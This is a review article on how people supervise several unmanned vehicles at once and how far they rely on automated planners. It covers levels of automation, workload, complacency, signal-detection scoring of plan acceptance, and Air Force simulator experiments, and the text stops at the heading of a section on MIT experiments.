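# Human supervision of multiple unmanned vehicles and reliance on automated planners

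## What supervisory control is and how reliance on a planner is measured

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for machines, monitors them and intervenes when needed, while software steers them directly. Power stations and airliners have worked this way for decades. Since about 2000, researchers have also studied whether one person can supervise several unmanned aircraft, ground robots or boats at once. The operator usually has help from an automated planner, which is software that assigns tasks to the vehicles, computes their routes or recommends a course of action. The planner is faster than a person and often better, but it is sometimes wrong, and much of the research is about whether the operator notices.

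Supervisory control is an older idea than drones. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. A computer on such a vehicle could work by itself for short stretches, leaving the operator to instruct it, watch it and take over. The US National Research Council (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, reported that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

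### From flying one aircraft to supervising several

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, describe flying one drone as three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle loop is navigation, which means reaching waypoints on time and staying out of forbidden or dangerous areas. The outermost loop is mission and payload management, in which someone reviews the sensor data and decides how to respond. Checking the health of the aircraft's systems runs alongside all three loops and gets whatever attention remains. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so a person who has to hand-fly an aircraft has little capacity left for the mission.

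When the review of multi-vehicle studies appeared, the Predator and Shadow drones each needed a crew of two. For one operator to control several vehicles instead, software has to run the inner control loops, and every study in the review had already automated the innermost one. The number of vehicles one operator can handle at once, which researchers call fan-out, was four or five in studies where software proposed mission decisions and the operator approved them. It reached eight to twelve only where software also acted on navigation or mission decisions without waiting for approval. These figures are rough because the reviewers assigned the degrees of automation afterward, to simulations that other people had built for other purposes.

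The number of vehicles one operator can supervise also depends on the task. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found that an experienced military drone operator could monitor the health of up to 15 aircraft but manage the missions and cameras of only three.

Suppose an operator has four aircraft and twelve sites to photograph before dark. The planner first allocates the sites among the aircraft, based on each aircraft's camera, position and fuel. It then computes a route for each aircraft around the areas that someone has marked as dangerous. Next, it schedules the order and times of the visits, ideally so that no two aircraft need the operator's attention in the same minute. Finally, it recommends a single plan or a short list on the screen, often ranked by a formula that adds up fuel, time and risk. In some systems, the operator instead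 starts by calling a play, which is a named team manoeuvre that the software turns into tasks and routes.

An error at one stage passes into the next. If the planner sends an aircraft whose camera cannot see through cloud to a cloudy site, the route may still be short and safe and the schedule orderly, so an operator who looks only at the map will notice nothing wrong. To catch the error, the operator needs information that the planner either lacks, such as the cloud cover, or has but uses incorrectly. In an experiment, the researchers have to supply this information, and how clearly the display shows it strongly affects how many errors people catch.

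### Levels of automation

Planners differ in how much they do before a person has a say. Most of this literature uses a ten-step scale that comes from Sheridan and Verplank's report. Later papers usually give the steps roughly as follows.

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
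| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Two levels of automation matter most for vehicle planners. At level 5, management by consent, the software acts only after the operator approves. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes in time. If the operator is busy elsewhere, management by consent can delay a good plan, while management by exception can let a bad one through. Consent also adds a decision for every plan, so with many vehicles the approvals alone can overload the operator. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues accept management by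 exception for tasks like shutting down a reactor that is close to going critical, where delay is the main danger. They think it is risky in command and control, where the situation is uncertain and a wrong action may be irreversible.

Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile typically left it in automatic mode, which gave them about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. The radar was known to show false targets when several batteries stood close together. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery that had targeted him. Fifteen seconds was too short to identify a false target or to ask anyone else whether the aircraft was friendly. The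 Army also acknowledged afterwards that it had no standard for Patriot training and that its procedures for the automatic mode were unclear, so the short veto window was not the only cause.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. They rate each stage separately because a single level of automation for a whole system hides differences between its parts. A drone control station might collect and filter sensor data with no human involvement, propose a plan for approval, and then fly the approved plan by itself. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan place planning, replanning and the allocation of resources in the third stage, decision selection. Automating the earlier stages can still make errors in a plan harder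 to catch, because if software has also chosen which data the operator sees, the operator may have no independent evidence to check the plan against.

Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list problems with both too much and too little automation. With too much, operators lose skills and lose track of the situation, take a long time to diagnose failures, and depend on software that may be brittle, meaning that it fails in situations its designers did not provide for. With too little, routine work overloads them, and their own biases and inconsistencies affect decisions. The level of automation can also change during a mission. Automation is adaptive if the system changes the level and adaptable if the operator does.

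Some specialists doubt that the scales predict much. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also agree that the field should move from constrained laboratory tasks towards the problems of real operating environments. This doubt matters for vehicle experiments because "management by consent" can mean glancing at one route for ten seconds in one laboratory and comparing plans at length in another.

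### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the mental demand that a task puts on the operator. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After a trial, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. In the full version, the operator also compares the six factors in 15 pairs, choosing the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. These choices determine how much each rating counts in the average. Many researchers skip this step and take the plain mean. Either score is the operator's own judgment after the trial, so it cannot be used to tell when the workload peaked.

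Operators tend to perform best at a moderate load. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan illustrate the effect of high load with an experiment in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles. Performance and situation awareness fell at 16, whether new targets came quickly or slowly, even though operators did not have to steer the missiles. Operators may approve plans without reading them when overloaded, or stop watching when they have almost nothing to do.

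Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is going on. Mica Endsley's 1995 account, which nearly all the vehicle studies use, divides it into three levels: perceiving the important elements, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. For the four aircraft in the example, perception is seeing that one has 40% of its fuel left. Comprehension is realising that this is not enough for the two sites it still has to visit. Projection is foreseeing that it will turn back before the second site and that no other aircraft can reach that site before dark. An operator who does not project ahead may see the signs of a planner's error without recognising it.

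Situation awareness is awkward to measure. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks questions such as where a given vehicle is heading. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan relay doubts that the freezes may disrupt the task and that people who expect questions may pay attention differently. Operators can instead rate their own awareness, but these ratings reveal more about how they judge themselves than about what they know, because people don't know what they have missed.

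### Following a planner that is wrong

Reliance is a neutral term for what the operator does with the planner's output, which may be to accept, check, change or reject it. It differs from trust, which is what the operator feels or reports. Misuse is accepting wrong advice and disuse is rejecting right advice. Both terms go back to a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Two other terms describe causes of inappropriate reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Complacency is checking the automation less than its error rate warrants, usually after a run of correct performance. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite a simulation with several combat drones in which operators had got used to proposals that were usually correct. At the higher levels of automation, these operators attacked more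 things that were not targets.

An early, careful study of reliance on a planner involved airliners, with one aircraft per person. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, a tool that displayed weather, routes, fuel and arrival times. Each pilot worked through the same four flights, all with storms in the way, and decided what the aircraft should do. Ten pilots sketched new routes themselves while the computer filled in fuel and altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools and also received a computer suggestion at the start of each case without asking for it.

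In the third case, a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the software suggested a poor route. It ran between two severe thunderstorm cells that might grow together, and very close to where an intense cell was forecast. The software had treated the forecast as certain. No alert warned of the danger, so pilots had to recognize it from the current and forecast weather maps and their own knowledge of Texas thunderstorms, which are notoriously volatile. Four of the ten pilots who saw the suggestion automatically chose the poor route, as did three of the ten who could ask the computer for a route and one of the ten who only sketched routes.

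One of the ten unaided pilots also chose the bad route, so the effect of the computer's suggestion is the difference between 40% and 10%. That estimate is imprecise: Layton and colleagues report no significance test for it, and a Fisher exact test on four in ten against one in ten gives a p-value of about 0.3. Their first case gives stronger evidence that the computer influenced pilots' choices. Nine of ten pilots in each of the two groups with computer routes took the computer's route, compared with two of ten who sketched their own, though every route the pilots chose in that case was reasonable.

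The pilots did consider alternatives to the bad plan. Nine of the ten in the automatic group, more than in either other group, worked out detailed routes on more than one side of the storms. Several of them drew the better western route but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then fell back on the computer's suggestion, which they never examined as closely. One said in the debriefing that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had picked. Layton and colleagues conclude that "overreliance" is too shallow a label. In their first case, sketching a route leg by leg had led pilots to zoom in where it passed close to the storm and ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong, whereas pilots who received a finished route on a national map had no reason to zoom in.

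Working without the planner had drawbacks too. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer, while 19 of the 20 pilots with computer routes went north. Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, later compared these pilots with 27 airline dispatchers who had used the same three designs. They concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's own thinking can change how that person assesses the situation, as well as which option they choose. If that is right, asking an operator for final approval is a weak safeguard, because the plan has already shaped the judgement meant to test it.

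### Scoring acceptances and rejections

Each pilot received at most one bad suggestion. With many plans to review, researchers can score how well each operator tells good plans from bad ones. For example, a planner might be right in 80 of 100 plans, and an operator might accept 76 of the 80 right plans and 10 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Planner right (80 plans) | Planner wrong (20 plans) |
|---|---|---|
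| Operator accepts | 76 (correct acceptance) | 10 (misuse) |
| Operator rejects | 4 (disuse) | 10 (correct rejection) |

The correct acceptance rate is 76/80, or 95%, and the correct rejection rate is 10/20, or 50%. Overall accuracy is (76 + 10)/100, or 86%. Accepting every plan unchecked would score 80%, so the operator's checking raised accuracy by six percentage points, because the operator rejected ten bad plans but also four good ones.

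Overall accuracy is a poor guide by itself. A second operator who accepts 70 of the right plans and 4 of the wrong ones also scores 86%, but stops 80% of the bad plans instead of 50%. Signal-detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and hearing, separates two things that accuracy mixes up: how well a person can tell the two kinds of plan apart, and how readily the person accepts in general. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, map the decision to use automation onto it. Accepting a right plan counts as a hit, rejecting one as a miss, and accepting a wrong plan as a false alarm. (An experimenter could equally treat the planner's error as the signal, in which case a hit is a caught error. The labels then change places, and the sensitivity stays the same.)

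Signal detection theory treats the operator's impression of how good a plan looks as a point on a line. The impressions of right and wrong plans form two overlapping bell curves, with right plans looking better on average. The operator accepts any plan that falls above some cut-off. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Bias (c) is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between those centres.

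Both come straight from the two acceptance rates. If 95% of right plans fall above the cut-off, the cut-off must lie 1.64 standard deviations below the centre of their curve. If 50% of wrong plans fall above it, it lies exactly at the centre of theirs. In symbols, with *z* converting a proportion into standard deviations:

d′ = *z*(0.95) − *z*(0.50) = 1.64 − 0 ≈ 1.6

c = −½ [*z*(0.95) + *z*(0.50)] = −½ (1.64 + 0) ≈ −0.8

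An operator who cannot tell right plans from wrong ones accepts both equally often and has a d′ of 0. At a d′ of 1.6, an operator with no bias towards accepting or rejecting would judge about 79% of each kind correctly. A negative c indicates a bias towards accepting plans, here of about 0.8 standard deviations. The second operator has a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about −0.2, and so is better at telling plans apart and much less inclined to accept them.

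The first operator's leaning of 0.8 towards accepting is nearly optimal if four plans in five are right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Under those conditions, the cut-off that gives the most correct decisions is the logarithm of the odds that a plan is wrong, divided by d′, which is ln(20/80)/1.64, or about −0.84. The operator still accepts half the bad plans, but shifting the cut-off would barely increase the number of correct decisions. A larger improvement would require the operator to get better at telling good plans from bad ones.

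If accepting a wrong plan does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the best cut-off favors neither accepting nor rejecting. The operator would accept about 64 of the right plans and 4 of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy would fall to just under 80%, slightly worse than accepting everything, but total harm would still drop from 44 units to about 33. This more careful operator would look worse in a study that reported only percent correct.

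These measures have limits that affect most vehicle experiments. Wrong plans are usually few, so estimates of how often an operator catches them are imprecise. Catching 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%, and an operator who catches all or none of them has an infinite *z*, which researchers have to correct. Chen and colleagues also list an outcome that a two-by-two table leaves out, in which the operator rejects a wrong plan and replaces it with another wrong one. The table also doesn't show how the operator reached a decision. Someone who accepts a plan after checking it against intelligence reports is counted the same as someone who accepts it unread, so Chen and colleagues separate how many sources a person consults from whether the person follows the advice. Identifying complacency in particular requires evidence of checking, such as which displays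 the person opened or, as with the airline pilots, a record of them thinking aloud.

Much of the later work on multi-vehicle planners tries to raise sensitivity by showing the operator more about the plan. It draws on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues set out in the same report. Transparency means how far an interface shows the planner's intentions, reasons and predicted outcomes, and the model sorts this information into three levels based on Endsley's. Level 1 is the planner's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 is its predictions, including the consequences of the plan, the chance of success and how uncertain those predictions are. Endsley's levels build on one another, whereas an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected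 result (levels 1 and 3). The aim is for operators to accept more right plans and reject more wrong ones. Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to make people trust a planner more, since an operator who can see that a planner is unreliable should trust it less. Each added level also gives the operator more to read, which may increase workload when there is least time to check the plan.

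## Air Force simulations of levels of automation, 2002 to 2013

The US Air Force Research Laboratory at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio studied for more than a decade how much an automated planner should do before involving the operator. Its early experiments compared overall arrangements, such as management by consent and management by exception. Later ones set the level of automation separately for each task, and a single best level became harder to identify.

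### Consent and exception with up to four aircraft

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people search for targets in a simulated mission. Each person worked with one, two and four aircraft, and under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. One group had a decision aid that was always right. For the other group, the experimenters planted errors so that the aid was right 95% of the time. They did not tell either group beforehand how accurate the aid was.

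Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that management by consent gave operators the best performance and situation awareness. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Mitchell and two co-authors report that, with a less reliable aid, operators' trust fell as the number of aircraft rose, but was higher when operators took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

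The laboratory ran a follow-up in 2004, but published accounts of its results disagree. Cummings and Mitchell report that the levels of automation made no difference in the second study. According to the paper with the two co-authors, both studies found management by consent better than management by exception. Cummings and Mitchell's account is more specific because it separates the two studies, so it seems safer to treat the advantage of consent as a result of one small experiment that the second may not have repeated.

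It is also unclear how well operators coped when the aid was wrong. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper measured how often people detected its errors, but neither later account reports the rate, or whether consent still produced better results when the recommendation was wrong. Only one of the two groups used the aid that was wrong 5% of the time, or once in every 20 recommendations, so there was little evidence on how well people caught errors. There is still reason to expect consent to help, because a wrong recommendation is then not carried out until a busy operator approves it.

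Cummings and Mitchell also object that both studies applied one level of automation to the whole job, from flying the aircraft to managing the mission, so nobody can tell which part of the job benefited. In two evaluations on MIIIRO, another simulator for supervising several aircraft, participants preferred to respond manually and made little use of the automation. An experiment on levels of automation mostly measures manual control with on-screen advice when operators do this.

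### The ALOA simulator

OR Concepts Applied built a simulator for the Air Force that allowed finer control over the level of automation. Johnson, Leen and colleagues (2005), in *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control*, defined several levels, from manual to fully autonomous, for each of four tasks: allocation, route planning, image analysis and weapon control. Experimenters could automate routing heavily and leave allocation largely to the operator, or the reverse.

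*Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance* (Miller, 2013), a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, gives the fullest account of a session. The operator sat at two monitors for trials of 15 minutes. New targets arrived five times per trial. Each time, the operator allocated them among the aircraft, had the software replan the routes, and approved a new route for each aircraft. Meanwhile, 30 images came in, and the operator had 20 seconds to count the green diamonds among the circles, squares and triangles in each one. A red aircraft appeared on the map 17 times, for ten seconds each time, and a warning light turned yellow 17 times. Questions also arrived in a chat window.

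In Miller's trials the software was right 80% of the time and made three kinds of error. Six of the 30 images came with a wrong count, which operators could discover only by counting for themselves. One allocation in five left at least one image unassigned, and the screen showed a total below 100%. One reroute in five included a route that broke the current rules of engagement. To notice this, operators had to check the route on the map for excessive threat or for straying from the targets, and compare it with the instruction in the chat window. Miller trained participants to spot and correct all three kinds of error and told them that the automation was "good but not perfect".

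Most of the other ALOA results come from *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), a summary report by the laboratory's own researchers that describes nine experiments on the simulator. Ruff and Calhoun give the number of participants for only two experiments, 12 in one and 24 in the other, and don't give the share of planner errors caught in any. They often report only the direction of an effect.

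### Checking the router, and ceasing to check it

The first ALOA experiment was partly a trial run of the simulator. Participants planned routes for one aircraft or for three, at three levels of automation. They took longer when automation was high because they were verifying the advice of an imperfect router. Ruff and Calhoun conclude that a highly automated planner needs an interface that conveys its reasons quickly. The extra time does not show how many of the router's errors the participants caught.

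The laboratory's researchers later added a timeline to a control station for four vehicles, with one bar per vehicle and the missions above. Operators could assign a mission by dragging it onto a vehicle's bar. Operators performed better with the timeline on all 12 types of task, and significantly better on eight. Some of the improved tasks did not involve the timeline, which suggests that it freed attention for the rest of the screen. The study did not specifically show that the timeline helped operators catch planner errors.

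In the second ALOA experiment, the researchers varied the level of automation separately for allocation and routing, which gave four combinations. At the low level the operator made more of the selections by hand, and at the high level the software did many of the steps. The operator always did the two tasks as a pair, allocation first and then routing. The researchers also varied how reliable the router was.

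Participants finished both tasks faster, on average, when the tasks had similar levels of automation than when the levels were mixed. Ruff and Calhoun call this automation transference, meaning that the level of automation of one task affects performance on another. Participants also did better on another task, image analysis, which was the most frequent in the mission, probably because high automation of other tasks left them more time to watch for new images. They reported fairly low workload, so the researchers could not say whether these results would hold for people under pressure.

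They therefore repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Operators again performed better on several tasks when the levels were similar than when they were mixed. This time Ruff and Calhoun attribute the result to mode errors, in which an operator acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. An operator who has just watched the software complete an allocation might assume that it will also pick the route, and wait when the choice is the operator's to make. If mode errors are the cause, designers who tune the level of each task separately could lose the benefit of the tuning, because operators can't keep track of the settings. The explanation is plausible, but Ruff and Calhoun infer it from better performance under similar levels, and an operator who is fully aware of both settings might still be slowed by switching between two ways of working.

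The same experiment produced the series' clearest sign of complacency. Under high automation, participants missed a router error that followed a run of trials in which the router was reliable. Under low automation, where participants did more of the routing themselves, the router's reliability affected performance less. Ruff and Calhoun do not say how many participants missed the error, how many correct trials preceded it, or how many people in the low-automation condition would have missed the same error.

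This result seems to conflict with the first experiment, where high automation slowed people down because they were checking. The results could both hold if operators verify each route while they keep finding errors and stop after finding none for a while. Participants also had less time to check in the second and third experiments, which added a second planning task, and the third also gave them a heavier load. Ruff and Calhoun do not report an experiment that separates these causes.

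A fourth experiment made checking routes more demanding. Participants had previously confirmed a few routing parameters on the screen, but now they had to inspect the route on the map and judge whether it was appropriate, which is closer to what a real supervisor would do. The researchers made the allocation advice unreliable as well as the routes. They found further evidence that how automated one task is affects performance on others. Ruff and Calhoun conclude only that the harm from unreliable advice needs more research.

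They next looked for explanations in the operators' individual traits. Twelve participants filled in questionnaires on personality, attention control, desire for control and propensity to trust before working on ALOA. Those who scored high on the personality trait labelled Emotion did the routing task more accurately at both levels of automation, but allocated more accurately only when allocation was highly automated. Each of the five personality traits was related to at least one measure. Ruff and Calhoun find it encouraging that so many relationships were significant despite the small sample, but there is reason to be more sceptical. In a sample of 12, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, and an analysis that relates many traits to many measures will produce some correlations that large by chance.

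### Software that changes the level

If high automation makes people complacent and low automation overloads them, the level of automation could change with the operator's needs. Several groups tried this approach, called adaptive automation. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser tested it with one person supervising aircraft and ground vehicles together. Miller cites an earlier study, from 1996, in which software returned an automated engine-monitoring task to the operator for ten minutes in the middle of a half-hour session. The researchers concluded that adaptive automation can increase the detection of automation failures.

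The Air Force version changed the level of automation according to the operator's performance. The simulator timed the operator on five kinds of task and compared each time with an expected window. Slow responses counted towards more automation and fast ones towards less. After enough of either, the level changed and the count restarted. Only the image analysis task changed level. In Miller's trials it had three levels. At the lowest, the operator picked the number of diamonds from eight options. At the middle level, the software highlighted one of the eight. At the highest, it showed only its own answer and accepted it automatically if the operator did not respond within 20 seconds, an arrangement called management by exception.

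In the first adaptive experiment, participants performed better on the image task and other tasks than with a fixed level of automation. They preferred the adaptive version and felt that it reduced their workload. But the level rose more often than it fell, so they spent much of their time at high levels of automation, where complacency is most likely.

Ruff and Calhoun attribute the drift to the benefits of automation. They write that people performed better at a high level, which made it harder to meet the conditions for lowering it. This is puzzling, because under the rule as Miller describes it, good performance lowers the level. Part of the explanation may be that the rule was based only on speed. In Miller's later data, accuracy on the images was far higher at the highest level than at the lowest (86% against 62%), but response times were no shorter (about 12.5 seconds against 12.0).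 If the earlier participants were similar, automation could have made them much more accurate without producing the fast responses needed to lower the level.

A speed-based rule also works badly when the planner makes errors, because checking an answer slows the operator and slow responses raise the level of automation. An operator who checks enough answers carefully ends up at the level where the software's answers take effect by default.

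To stop the drift, the researchers made the rule asymmetrical. Starting from the reset point, three slow responses raised the level and two fast ones lowered it. Compared with a fixed level, the new rule improved the speed and accuracy of image analysis, and it kept participants at lower levels of automation. The researchers compared each rule only with a fixed level, so the evidence that asymmetry caused the lower levels comes from comparing separate experiments.

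The gains might also have come from the change of level itself, which interrupts the routine and could make the operator more alert, rather than from matching the level to performance. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this with 24 participants in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*. The level followed performance under the asymmetrical rule for one group and changed with elapsed time for the other, at a frequency taken from an earlier performance-based study. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

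This could mean that any change of level is enough, but the experiment is too small to establish that. With 12 people in each group, a difference has to be very large, about 1.2 standard deviations, for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The performance-based group also had significantly more level changes, so the two groups differed in the number of changes as well as in what triggered them. Ruff and colleagues recommend a yoked design, in which each person in the control group gets the same changes at the same moments as a partner in the adaptive group.

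### A thesis motivated by complacency

Miller's thesis addressed a different flaw in the rule, which gave every task the same weight. One participant in an earlier study had exploited this by rushing through the easy warning lights, which kept the level of automation low and gave a false impression of good performance while more important work suffered. Miller wanted a rule that would keep operators involved without rewarding them for neglecting more important tasks. The thesis opens with a discussion of complacency and cites a study by Muthard and Wickens in which operators detected only 30% of the automation errors that the experimenters had planted.

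Thirty-two volunteers took part, 26 of them military employees and six from a paid pool. They were young lieutenants and students from local colleges, not drone operators. Each completed three trials with the 80% reliable automation. One group had the old rule, which counted every task equally. For the other, Miller multiplied each result by a factor based on the task's priority and frequency. A red aircraft counted five times as much as an image or a warning light, and an allocation or a reroute counted six times as much.

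The weighted rule made no significant difference to accuracy or speed on any task. Accuracy on images was 69% with the weights and 68% without. The weighted group tended to spend less time at the highest level of automation, about 70 seconds of a 900-second trial compared with 163, but the difference fell just short of significance. Its automation level also changed about twice as often, seven to nine times per trial compared with about four.

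The expected time windows probably explain many of those changes, because they fitted the participants badly. Miller allowed six to nine seconds for a red aircraft, but participants who spotted one took 3.8 seconds on average. The average reroute took 25 seconds against a window of 33 to 36, and the average allocation took 11 seconds against a window of six to nine. An ordinary allocation therefore counted as slow, and the ordinary reroute that followed it counted as fast. Given the weights, one slow allocation was enough to raise the level from the reset point, and one fast reroute was enough to lower it from there. The level therefore depended largely on the kind of task that had just come up, rather than on how well the operator was coping.

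Miller did not score how many of the software's errors participants caught, but the accuracy figures for the image task allow some inferences.

| Level of automation for the image task | What the operator saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Eight possible counts | 62% |
| Middle | Eight counts, one highlighted by the software | 72% |
| High | One count, to accept or reject | 86% |

The highlighted answer was right 80% of the time, so at the middle level a participant who always clicked it would have beaten the average participant by about eight points. Some of that gap must come from participants overruling correct answers or running out of time, but the data do not show how much each contributed.

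At the high level, participants did slightly better than the software alone. If they rejected none of its right answers, they must have caught 30% of its wrong ones to reach 86%. If they rejected 5% of the right answers, they must have caught half of the wrong ones, and if they rejected 10%, they must have caught 70%. These figures are rough because participants spent only about an eighth of the time at this level and so saw few images there. The comparison between levels also somewhat favors the high level, because when time ran out there, the software's answer counted and was usually right, while a timeout at the other two levels counted as a miss.

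Participants' reliance on the software should be judged in light of their low accuracy without help. Suppose an operator's own count is right 62% of the time, the software's is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the software is right about 71% of the time, so deferring to it is the better choice even though some of its answers will be wrong. Miller describes participants who reasoned much like this at the middle level. If the software's count was one higher than their own, they assumed they had missed a diamond. At the high level, where they could only accept or reject, some said it had been easier to justify being off by one than being completely wrong.

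Miller's routing results bear more directly on planner errors, but the conclusion drawn from them is doubtful. The weighted group completed fewer replanning cycles per trial, 6.1 against 6.7, a significant difference. (The text reverses the groups at one point, but the table and the argument agree.) Miller takes this as a sign of greater trust in the router. But each trial contained five reroutes, one of them faulty, and correcting a fault took an extra cycle, so an operator who caught every error and never replanned without need would complete six. An average just above six could come from nearly perfect operators, or from a mixture of people who missed the faulty route and people who replanned good ones. The thesis has no measure of whether the final routes were right, so the results can't show which explanation is correct.

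The counts for allocation look worse. Someone who completed all five allocations and repeated the faulty one would have pressed the allocate button six times, but participants averaged 5.4. If they all completed five, they redid at most about 40% of the faulty allocations, even though the screen clearly showed a total below 100%. Some participants may have skipped an allocation, so this figure is only weak evidence of how often they detected the fault.

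The weighted group did report being less surprised by the automation. This was the only significant difference among the 11 questions participants answered after each trial, and one such result in 11 can easily arise by chance. Workload was moderate and almost the same in the two groups, at 52 and 53 on the 100-point NASA-TLX scale. Miller calculated these scores without participants' ratings of their own performance.

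### Operators who change the level

In adaptable automation the operator sets the level, which avoids the need to design a rule for changing it but adds a decision to the operator's work. Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues compared the two approaches in a 2012 ALOA experiment. In some trials the automation level of the image task changed with the participant's performance, and in others participants could change it whenever they liked. When participants controlled the level themselves, they were slightly better at noticing changes on the display but took slightly longer over the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating keeps people alert to unexpected events, and that managing the settings takes time.

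The level of automation participants chose may matter more than how they performed. The more extraverted participants picked the highest level, at which the software acted on its recommendation unless they vetoed it, and the less extraverted ones tended to pick the middle level, which required their consent. Ruff and Calhoun call the correlation very strong. If it is real, adaptable automation lets operators choose a level based on preferences that have little to do with how reliable the planner is, and those who like to delegate would get the least protection from a bad plan.

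An earlier experiment compared two ways of switching between the cameras of two aircraft. One was a plain switch, and the other was a transition that rose to an overhead view and then descended to the new camera. The researchers expected the transition to make operators more aware of the second aircraft's surroundings, and it improved decisions about where to move the camera next. The results again favoured some operator control, in this case a version that let the operator steer the overhead view and choose when to descend. However, the fully automatic version showed that view for only two seconds, and Ruff and Calhoun acknowledge that showing it for longer might have worked as well.

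The laboratory took the adaptable approach furthest in a concept called FLEX-IT, short for Flexible Levels of Execution – Interface Technologies. An operator could fly an aircraft by stick and throttle, sketch its path for the next few minutes, or call a play by voice and let the software plan the tasks, switching between these levels at any time. Nineteen drone operators who saw storyboards and a demonstration rated it promising. In a separate test of the sketching mode, people could usually lay out a path in under a minute, and the researchers estimated that this would save 90% of the attention needed to fly the same path by hand. These studies examined usability and did not test what operators would do when the software planned a play badly. That question was still open for IMPACT, the Air Force's later multi-vehicle planner, which is also built around plays.

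### Routine work and recovery from failure

The Air Force experiments took place during a wider debate over whether the amount of automation is generally related to human performance. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it worsened situation awareness and made people worse at recovering when the automation failed. Specialists call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing an action.

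Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the result in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They observed licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had shown no effect of the degree of automation but had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. A proper test needs automation that makes routine work easier and then fails in a way that the operators have to deal with themselves. If extra automation doesn't improve routine work, there may be no benefit to lose when it fails.

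That reply defends the theory against one negative result, but it leaves open whether professionals in a complex system behave like participants in laboratory studies. Trained operators may have more independent information about what the system is doing and more practice in doubting it. Miller's volunteers were lieutenants and students with an hour or two on a new simulator, and the 2002 experiment had only 12 people, so these samples are not strong evidence for either side.

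Onnasch and colleagues would predict the missed router error on ALOA. The first ALOA experiment fits their findings less well, since high automation slowed routine routing instead of speeding it up. In Ruff, Narayanan and Draper's study, management by consent beat both manual control and management by exception, so performance peaked at the middle level. The adaptive experiments hardly bear on the trade-off, because they varied automation only for counting shapes in images, an information-analysis task, and left allocation and routing at a fixed level. In allocation and routing, software chooses an action, and this is the kind of automation where Onnasch and colleagues found the harm. The Air Force did not test whether temporarily returning these tasks to the operator would help anyone catch a bad route.

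## MIT's experiments with a schedule adviser for four aircraft

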